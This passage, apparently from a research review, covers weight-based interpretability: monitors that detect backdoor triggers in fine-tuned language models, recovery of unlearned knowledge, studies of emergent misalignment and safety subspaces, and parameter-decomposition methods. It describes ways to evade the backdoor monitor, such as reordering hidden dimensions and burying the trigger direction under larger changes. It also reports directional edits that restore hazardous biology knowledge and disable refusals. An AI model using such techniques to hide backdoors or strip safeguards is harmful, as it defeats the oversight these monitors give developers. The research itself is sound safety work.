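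The method then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. Later, it flags any input whose activations have a cosine similarity outside the recorded range for at least one direction.

This method is well suited to detecting backdoors. A trigger phrase produces similar inputs h in every training example that contains it, so the terms g₁hᵀ, g₂hᵀ, … add up to (g₁ + g₂ + …)hᵀ, which has rank one. Repetition was a nuisance in the earlier example with duplicated sentences, but here the monitor is meant to detect the repeated phrase.

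The rate of false alarms should fall as the number of ordinary conversations grows. If n conversations are all of the same kind, the chance that the last one falls outside the range set by the others along one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is at most 2t/n. The backdoor experiments used about 45,000 conversations and separate ranges for the user's and the model's text, which gives a limit of about 10 percent. The measured rate was between 0.2 and 0.7 percent. One likely reason it was so far below the limit is that an unusual conversation falls outside many ranges at once.

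### Backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rate as 93 to 100 percent across nine kinds of backdoored model, but their table gives 66.7 percent for one of them, in which any of the words "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" is a trigger. They attribute the lower rate to the common words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. But when they repeated the experiment with three invented words, the rate rose only to 69.7 percent.

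The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each method flagged on five models that other researchers had poisoned during RL. The method in the third column uses an SVD of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones. The fourth measures how much fine-tuning changed the activations overall. BEAT is an existing backdoor detector that uses only the model's responses.

| Model | WeightWatch | No subtraction | Activation change | BEAT |
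|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 6.7 | 97.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 41.2 | 11.5 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 51.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 8.0 |

WeightWatch raised false alarms on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the last two methods on about 2 percent, and the version without subtraction on about 10 percent. Subtracting the original weights clearly helps, although the triggers in models 2 and 5 were detectable without it. The comparison with activations is less fair, because the activation method measured one number at one layer and one token, while WeightWatch checked every token along hundreds of directions. Monitoring the same number of random directions in the same way would show how much of WeightWatch's success comes from the weight change.

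PCA of the activations could also separate triggered prompts from others in model 5, but only with hundreds of triggered examples, and it failed with ten. This is the practical reason to use weights, since someone looking for an unknown backdoor may have no triggered examples.

A flag doesn't necessarily mean that a backdoor works. Zhong and Raghunathan trained some of the models themselves and found that the backdoors took full effect at around step 250. For the simplest kind of trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It was apparently detecting that the phrase had appeared in training.

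The monitor may also miss a repeated attack. The published procedure widens the normal range after every flag, so a second prompt with the same trigger could fall inside it. An operator could avoid this by checking each flagged input before updating the range.

### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to forget a topic, which researchers call unlearning. WeightWatch flagged 91 percent of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 percent of responses to harmful requests in a model trained to break down when it receives such requests. WeightWatch flagged only 36 percent in Zephyr-RMU, which was meant to forget dangerous biology and hacking. The false alarm rate stayed below 2 percent.

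Zhong and Raghunathan then tested whether the directions cause the forgetting. Whenever an input set off an alarm along a direction u, they removed that direction from the activations:

a − (a·u)u

Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2 percent. Removing the flagged directions raised it to 56.2 percent, recovering 77 percent of the loss. (The paper calls this 77 percent of the original performance, but 56.2 is 88 percent of the original score.) Scores on general knowledge, school maths and everyday reasoning hardly changed. This meets the condition that an intervention should change the target behaviour and little else, and it shows that unlearning had hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it.

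The recovery required a more sensitive monitor that also flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary inputs. When the monitor flagged only 0.9 percent of them, the biology score rose only to 39.7 percent. The method did not fully work on the Harry Potter model, which named the series correctly after the intervention but gave R. L. Stine as the author.

The same technique can disable safeguards. It made the model trained to refuse harmful requests comply with 82 percent of them when combined with a compliant opening written into the model's response. The opening alone had no effect.

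### Looking for unknown behaviour

In the most open-ended test, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). For each direction, another language model summarised ten of the conversations with the highest similarity to it and ten of those with the lowest. Zhong and Raghunathan then counted keywords in the summaries.

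Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a separate test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its responses, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that nobody had documented Qwen's preference before. The discovery is modest, but it came from the weights and the test confirmed it. The number of emoji directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji, since OLMo had fewer than Llama but used emoji far more often.

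All three models also had a few directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data are public, and samples of 3,000 examples from its two fine-tuning sets each contained three or four about Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent of the samples but produced no directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour. Some labels may instead reflect the million conversations more than the weights. Summarising the extremes of random directions would show how often topics such as Midjourney turn up by chance.

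Many directions had no clear topic. At the lowest extreme of one Llama direction, the first conversation was Chinese political writing, but the others included programming questions, Japanese grammar and a menu. A reader who looked only at the first conversation would have called it a political direction.

An auditor can compute the directions without any data but needs data to interpret them. An auditor who never runs the trigger phrase through the model won't see what the backdoor does, even if its direction is among those computed. The method also needs the original weights. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that a developer could evade it by reordering the model's hidden dimensions, although the unusually large difference in weights would reveal this.

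Ranking directions by size could also let an attacker hide the one that matters. In the poisoned model examined most closely, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was only the twelfth largest in its matrix. It made the top 20, but an attacker who knew the cut-off could push it off the list by adding enough larger, harmless changes.

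## Whether safety behaviour and values have their own directions

The directions that Zhong and Raghunathan could interpret concerned narrow behaviours, such as using emoji or responding to a trigger phrase, but claims about safety are often broader. A behaviour is what a model does in one kind of situation, such as declining a dangerous request. A disposition is a tendency that appears in many situations, such as giving reckless advice about medicine, money and sport. A goal or value is a preference between outcomes that holds across situations, so an agent with one will change its actions when its usual way of getting the outcome it prefers stops working.

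Each claim needs different evidence from an experiment that changes a weight-space direction.

| Claim | What changing the direction should do |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Change how the model handles new requests of the same kind, and little else |
| Disposition | Change its responses on topics unlike those used to find the direction |
| Goal or value | Change which outcome it pursues, but not its ability to pursue outcomes |

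Rosser's "refusal" atom would fail the first test, because it was unrelated to dangerous requests. A direction can also pass the second test and fail the third, because a model can give reckless advice on every topic without having the goal of harming anyone.

### An agent with two goals

The experimenter who decomposed the MNIST gradients also proposed a test for goals. Langosco and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agent learned to go to the corner, and to the cheese if it was nearby.

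The proposal is to save the gradients from such a run and decompose them. If the agent learns to seek the corner first, that goal should appear in components that are large early in training and shrink later, while the cheese goal should appear in components that grow later. Removing the late components should then produce an agent that reaches the corner and ignores the cheese. The experimenter expected the reverse edit, which keeps only the cheese goal, to be harder. A more complex version would add stars to the maze and try to remove the agent's pursuit of stars but not of cheese.

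Nobody seems to have published this experiment or a close variant. The nearest result comes from the modular-addition network, where subtracting one component removed some memorisation and improved generalisation, but these are two ways of doing the same task rather than separate goals.

The timing might not separate the two goals, because while the cheese is always in the corner, both goals lead to the same moves and each reward can strengthen both. The goals also presumably share the computation for finding a path through a maze, so an edit that damages this computation would look like the loss of a goal.

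Overlap between the directions would cause another problem. Suppose that learning about the corner moved the weights by a and learning about the cheese moved them by b, where a and b are unit vectors 45 degrees apart. Removing the component along a from the total change, a + b, leaves b − 0.71a, which has half the squared length of b, so the edit would probably weaken the cheese goal too. Subtracting a itself would leave b intact, but an SVD may not find a.

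A fair test would put the cheese far from the corner and count how often the agent reaches each one before the edit, after it, and after random edits of the same size. An agent that has lost only the cheese goal should still reach the corner in unfamiliar mazes. Blocking its usual path would show whether it pursues the corner or just tends to move up and to the right.

### Broad misbehaviour from a rank-one adapter

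The evidence from language models is about dispositions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their misalignment rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

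Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. For a layer input h, such an adapter adds (a·h)b to the layer's output, where a and b are learned vectors. Whatever the prompt, it can only add or subtract a multiple of b. This does not by itself show that b is the model's direction for bad values.

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues found similar activation directions in separately fine-tuned models. Nadaf compared three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that activations at three shared locations can partly replace one another across such models.

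The signature in the weights is less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-one setup on a model with 14 billion weights and also got broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in the adapter during training. Rao and colleagues saw one sudden turn in the adapter's vectors, around step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. When they later alternated between good and bad advice, the vectors oscillated whether the model was getting better or worse. The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

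Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that separates eight misaligned behaviours, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. But Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which it mostly failed to reproduce in models with public weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers.

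### More freedom, less misalignment

If fine-tuning on insecure code trained a model's single direction for bad values, unrestricted fine-tuning could use that direction too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with adapters of different ranks. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

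| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 93 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning produced misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time. Rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4 percent across several random seeds, and training on secure code instead produced almost no misaligned answers. Some of the models often answered ordinary questions with code, which would hide misalignment. But the misalignment rate also fell among coherent prose answers as adapter rank increased, from 15.8 percent at rank 1 to 3.1 percent at rank 64.

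Drake and Eberstadt also measured a "persona direction", the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-one adapter moved the model's activations towards this direction, with a cosine of 0.17. Unrestricted fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it, with a cosine of −0.10. Unrestricted fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away, so this movement reflects the training method more than the data.

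They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding, so training instead strengthens a bad persona already in the model. Their evidence that higher ranks learn the coding task better is weak, because the share of insecure code was 1.4 percent at both rank 1 and rank 32, and 5.4 percent at rank 64. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low rank.

The result also depends on the data. Unrestricted fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 1 percent for good medical advice. A rank-one adapter can therefore show that one direction is enough to produce misalignment, but not how ordinary fine-tuning produces it or whether it will. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that in one unrestricted fine-tuning change, the top direction held only 4.2 percent of the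 total squared size, though this was still 6.6 times as much as in random noise.

### Does a sufficient direction store the disposition?

A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, as in the earlier three-weight network. To test whether it is necessary, researchers have to block it and see whether the behaviour still appears.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a four-dimensional "persona subspace" for each of four domains. On a scale where 1 means identical, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped with one another even more, at 0.80, but mostly lay outside the shared persona subspace.

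Nadaf then tested the persona subspace in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.5 with a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradient | 26.6 | 26.7 with no removal |
| Keep only the part of the weight gradient inside it | 11.5 | 26.7 with the whole gradient |
| Add it to the activations of a model without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4 | None with a random vector |

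The second and third rows are the most direct tests of the inference. Weight updates inside the subspace were enough to produce some misalignment, but updates outside it produced as much as ordinary training did, so weight updates did not have to lie in the subspace to cause misalignment.

This is compatible with the first row because a network can produce the same activations in several ways. Suppose one layer can write to two directions, x and p, and a later layer already adds twice the amount of x to p. Training the first layer to write one unit of x then produces two units of p, even if the first layer never writes to p directly. Filtering p out of the first layer's gradient doesn't prevent this, but removing p from the activations does.

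The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the gradient experiments trained only two kinds of weight matrix, while the activation experiments trained seven. Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to play a bad character at all.

Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment, and editing such a model's weights did even less. In the published models, the persona component made up 0.3 percent of the total squared weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the columns of the matrices that write to the model's activations, then measured the persona directions again. About 97 percent of what they contained lay inside the subspace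 that the edit was meant to clear.

Results from other models also count against misalignment being stored in a single place. Drake and Eberstadt cut misalignment from 21 to 10 percent by removing a model's persona direction. But when they pushed a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent. Random pushes of the same size didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push. If the direction simply stored the disposition, pushing the model away from it should not have increased misalignment.

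The persona subspace may work more like an instruction that selects a character, with the knowledge needed to play that character stored elsewhere in the weights. Nadaf found the subspace without changing any weights, by telling the model to read a speaker as reckless or cautious. Adding it to a model without the bad training was enough to produce misaligned answers. That model could therefore already work out what a reckless adviser would say on many topics.

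Even a direction that selects a character is weak evidence about goals, because the experiments score written answers to questions. None of them tests whether a model would give something up to bring about a harmful outcome, or find another way to do it if the first failed.

### What the first gradient contains

Gradients are even less specific. Nadaf defined a misalignment score as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, and calculated how much the first fine-tuning step would change it. The table gives the cosine between that step and the gradient of the score.

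| Training text | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Ordinary chat has a higher cosine with misalignment than insecure code does, so insecure code's cosine mostly reflects something that all real text has in common. The connection seems strong compared with the random direction, but random directions are a poor null model here, as they were for the gradients of image classifiers.

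A paired comparison found a small effect of intent. In 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code raised the score more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The average difference was about 7 percent of their shared effect. After training, the order reversed in the models' answers, with 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned for models trained on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained with the educational framing.

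Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace from the weight changes of the misaligned models and found that the loss curved about seven times as much there as in a random subspace. This result is equally hard to interpret, because harmless fine-tuning might also move the weights along high-curvature directions, and Nadaf hasn't tested whether it does.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Other researchers have looked for the directions that safety training changes. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that a model's safety depended on a sparse region containing less than 3 percent of its weights. Freezing that region did not stop later fine-tuning from undermining safety. This fits Nadaf's finding that training can produce the same behaviour in another way.

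Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whole subspaces in five language models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and harmless, and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the leading directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions.

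The table's percentages are calculated from their scores and show how much of fine-tuning's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The random directions come from an SVD of a random matrix.

| Model | Maths, alignment directions | Maths, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
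| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, and so aren't specific to safety. That fits the results for the two smallest models. In the other three, the alignment directions had a clear advantage over random ones for harmfulness but little or none for maths. The maths percentages are noisy, though. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 7B's maths score by only 7 points, so one point is 14 percent of the effect.

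A second experiment gives stronger evidence against a separate safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent maths and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the weight change. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, while maths performance fell faster. Removing the alignment directions therefore had no particular benefit for safety.

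They also measured how much the leading directions of different weight changes overlap. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k and m dimensions, the overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k and m in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k, m)/d. For two random planes in three dimensions, this is 2/3, so a high overlap means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

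All the pairs compared in the study overlapped more than expected by chance. Useful and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, one might expect the greatest overlap to be between safety training and harmful fine-tuning, since they change safety in opposite directions. In models trained specifically for safety as part of the study, useful fine-tuning and safety training overlapped most.

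This is good evidence that the largest directions serve general learning, but the measure could easily miss a small safety-specific part. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share a single safety direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is only 0.01. The experiments therefore don't fully support the claim that safety isn't linearly separable.

### Separating harmful output from refusal

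In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such a small part by choosing individual weights instead of leading directions. They used gradients to find weights that support harmful responses, excluded any that also matter for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero. Removing at most 0.001 percent of the weights (140,000 in a model with 14 billion) sharply reduced harmful responses, even when other methods had bypassed the model's refusals.

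General abilities mostly survived, although instruction-following got worse and the models refused some harmless requests. Neither removing random weights of similar magnitude nor removing the next-ranked weights had the same effect. The method couldn't isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't work for every ability.

Orgad and colleagues found that editing weights chosen for one kind of harmful output, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. The researchers could also impair refusal without impairing harmful output, and the reverse. Refusing a harmful request and being able to carry it out therefore depend on at least partly different weights.

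Emergent misalignment depended on another set of weights. Removing that set before fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment, but the model still learned the bad advice. In most cases this also worked when the researchers chose the weights using one topic and fine-tuned on another. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful responses did not help. Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests.

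In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had tried to find narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned in general. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that narrow solutions exist but that ordinary training rarely produces them.

These findings are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues', because a behaviour can depend on a small set of weights that doesn't show up in the largest directions of a weight change. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes one or two directions associated with general abilities from the gradients during safety training. This leaves thousands of directions in which a model can learn to be safe, so the method doesn't require safety to have its own subspace.

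Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they identified are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient, since keeping only those weights would leave no working model. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. The edit is useful for safety because it makes harmful text harder for the model to produce, but a model can lose an ability without any change in what it would choose to do.

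## Decomposing trained weights by their causal effect

Orgad and colleagues picked out weights using a behaviour they could already name. To discover what else a network computes, researchers have to divide up all of its weights before they know what any part does. The quickest way is to take an SVD of each weight matrix. Newer methods look for parts that are necessary on only some inputs.

### Reading singular vectors as words

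In 2022, Millidge and Black ran an SVD on the weight matrices of trained language models and translated the singular vectors into words, much as the logit lens does with activations. The resulting directions were often interpretable, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a paper on a related method. Attention heads suit this approach well because their matrices have low rank. In GPT-2, the matrix that describes what a head copies from one token to another has rank 64, so 64 pairs of input and output directions describe it completely.

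Brown reports similar results for the image classifier VGG-16. Its singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than single neurons. But as in the language models, the top direction was consistently harder to interpret than the others. It tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture that many image classes share.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of each matrix in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with a null model, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which random weights follow. Some types of matrix stayed close to the law, but others clearly departed from it among both the smallest and the largest singular values. Keeping only the top few directions can therefore discard something the network learned.

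Where the singular values departed from the law, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the principal components of the layer's activations, an overlap Merullo and colleagues had suspected. A readable singular vector may therefore reveal what the layer's inputs usually contain but little about what the layer does with them.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP blocks into singular directions and reports that a single head can perform several independent computations. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* recommends SVD because it requires no training and works on the model's own weights rather than an approximation of them.

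### What an SVD can't separate

An SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, but a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a network passes five features through two hidden units, its weight matrix has a rank of at most two, so an SVD gives at most two directions for the five features. These directions also have to be perpendicular, which is why they blended the two overlapping concepts in the earlier example.

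An SVD also doesn't account for anything that happens after the matrix. Suppose a layer amplifies one input pattern tenfold and another twofold, and a ReLU comes next. The SVD ranks the tenfold pattern first even if that pattern always makes its hidden units negative, in which case the ReLU outputs zero and the pattern has no effect on the network's output.

One way round this is to build networks with a simpler nonlinearity. *Weight-based Decomposition* studies bilinear MLPs, in which hidden unit k multiplies two weighted sums of the input x, giving (wₖ·x)(vₖ·x). An output that adds up the hidden units with weights uₖ is then

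Σₖ uₖ(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ uₖwₖvₖᵀ

The matrix Q describes the whole computation, including the nonlinearity, so decomposing Q leaves nothing out. However, this only works for networks built with such layers.

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to find a better basis for existing networks by using flat directions in the loss. If a layer's activations never vary along some direction, or nothing later in the network depends on that direction, the weights attached to it can change without affecting the output. Their method, the Local Interaction Basis, drops such directions, then aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. This Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to the previous layer's.

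In a modular-addition network and a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method gave features that interacted more sparsely than those from PCA. In language models, it didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability, and the group concluded that it wasn't applicable to such models in its current form. Like an SVD, a basis can't contain more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### Components that the network can do without

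Several of the same researchers then gave up looking for a basis. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the network's whole weight vector θ* into a sum of components:

θ* ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component is a direction in weight space that can involve every layer. For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. The paper argues that a single vector in weight space would still implement this fact. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged otherwise.

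Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains a set of weight components that should add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. At every training step, the method uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how much the output depends on each component. It then runs the network using only the sum of the most important components as its weights, and adjusts those components to reproduce the original output.

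To encourage simple components, the method penalises Σ|λ|ᵖ, where the λ are the singular values of a component's matrices and p is between 0 and 1. This penalty favours low rank. With p = ½, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single singular value of √2, with the same sum of squares, gives only 1.19.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, with a small error. One network stored features in superposition, and another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. The third spread each function over several layers, so decomposing one matrix at a time could not have isolated it.

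### Why gradients gave way to learned importance

This method takes far too much memory and compute for a language model. Each component has as many numbers as the network has weights, so storing 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. The gradients require one backward pass for each output, and a language model has one output for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

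Gradients can also badly underestimate the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets 99.995 percent of the attention, and the derivative of that share with respect to its score is only about 0.000045. If one component supplies the whole score of 10, the gradient estimate of the change from removing it is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. In fact, the share falls to one half. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes saturated attention of this kind as a known weakness of gradient attributions.

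Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed later in 2025, addressed both problems. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss, which training makes as small as possible. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and they needn't be perpendicular. A second neural network looks at the activations and predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. The method tests these predictions by actually removing subcomponents. It multiplies each one by

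m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 may stay, go, or remain in part. Training makes the output match the original under these removals, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The network must tolerate the removal of unimportant subcomponents in any combination, because removing them all at once can hide effects that cancel. For example, if one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. Both could therefore pass as unimportant in a test that only removes them together.

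Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. For each training example, it could include an invented component that produces the right output by itself and is marked as important only for that example. These components would reproduce every output without reflecting how the network works. Leaving some of them switched on for other examples reveals the problem, because they interfere with one another.

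### Choosing the worst removals

Random removals can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 1, half up and half down. Removing a random fraction of each typically shifts the output by about 3, because most of the effects cancel out. Removing only the 50 that shift it up changes the output by 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It keeps the random removals and adds others, which a separate optimiser chooses by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. They found that decompositions trained without these adversarial removals failed when subjected to them.

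But an unrestricted search for the worst case would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits always contribute a little noise, and the 100 small effects could be just this noise. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, to keep it from exploiting noise in a single text. They say they don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

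VPD also has a new penalty to discourage subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs, such as one when their input is positive and another when it is negative. A subcomponent that is fully important on s tokens in a batch adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent that is fully important on 512 tokens adds about 4,610, while two that are fully important on 256 tokens each add a total of about 4,100, so splitting the jobs between two subcomponents lowers the penalty.

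### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The main test used a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these had any effect, and on average 205 were important at any one token.

The table shows the model's loss on held-out text after each removal. The last column gives the percentage of training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

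| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8 |

The roughly 205 subcomponents that supposedly explain a prediction perform like the original model did about an eighth of the way through its training. Much of what the model learned after that depends on subcomponents the explanation leaves out.

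Removals chosen to be harmful do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removals, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, so tokens the original would produce kept a geometric average of 44 percent of their probability. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, a level at which the predictions can't resemble the original's. The model therefore depends on some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents.

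### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, wide networks with sparse activations trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks. Transcoders trained the usual way, to match the activations at each layer, raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts. This held for all three ways Bushnaq and colleagues counted the parts.

Training the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is trained, removed VPD's advantage. The transcoders then did well under the conditions they were trained for and badly under others. The table gives the rise in loss after replacing the MLP blocks. "Clean inputs" means each replacement receives the original model's activations, and "inputs with errors" means it receives what the earlier replacements produced.

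| Method | Same conditions as in training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |

VPD doesn't train for any one of these conditions, so its range covers all of them. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each block does. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation, although a well-matched transcoder predicts the output better.

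To compare interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders with the usual training and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The subcomponents scored this well only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, a change that barely affected the loss.

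Transcoders also tend to split one general feature into several narrow ones when they are made larger. By contrast, VPD ended with 6,500 to 7,000 active subcomponents (by a stricter count than before) whether it had half as many available as in the main run or four times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent for one kind of transcoder. That figure is less convincing because many subcomponents may have had no match at all. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match between two VPD runs of the same size averaged only 0.48.

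### Attention spread over several heads

Attention is where VPD offers something that most earlier methods lack. A head decides how much one token attends to an earlier one by multiplying a query from the first, W_Q x, by a key from the second, W_K y. If both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the attention score is a sum over pairs of them:

score = Σ (v_c·x)(u_c·R u_c′)(v_c′·y)

Subcomponent c belongs to W_Q and c′ to W_K, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because W_Q and W_K contain the weights of all the heads in a layer, a single subcomponent can act in several heads.

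In the second layer, one head puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several others do so less strongly. One pair of subcomponents seemed responsible for this. Its query part was important on 96.7 percent of tokens and its key part on 99.8 percent. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to them, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect. The heads mostly read from different directions in the activations, so together they may carry more information forward than one head could.

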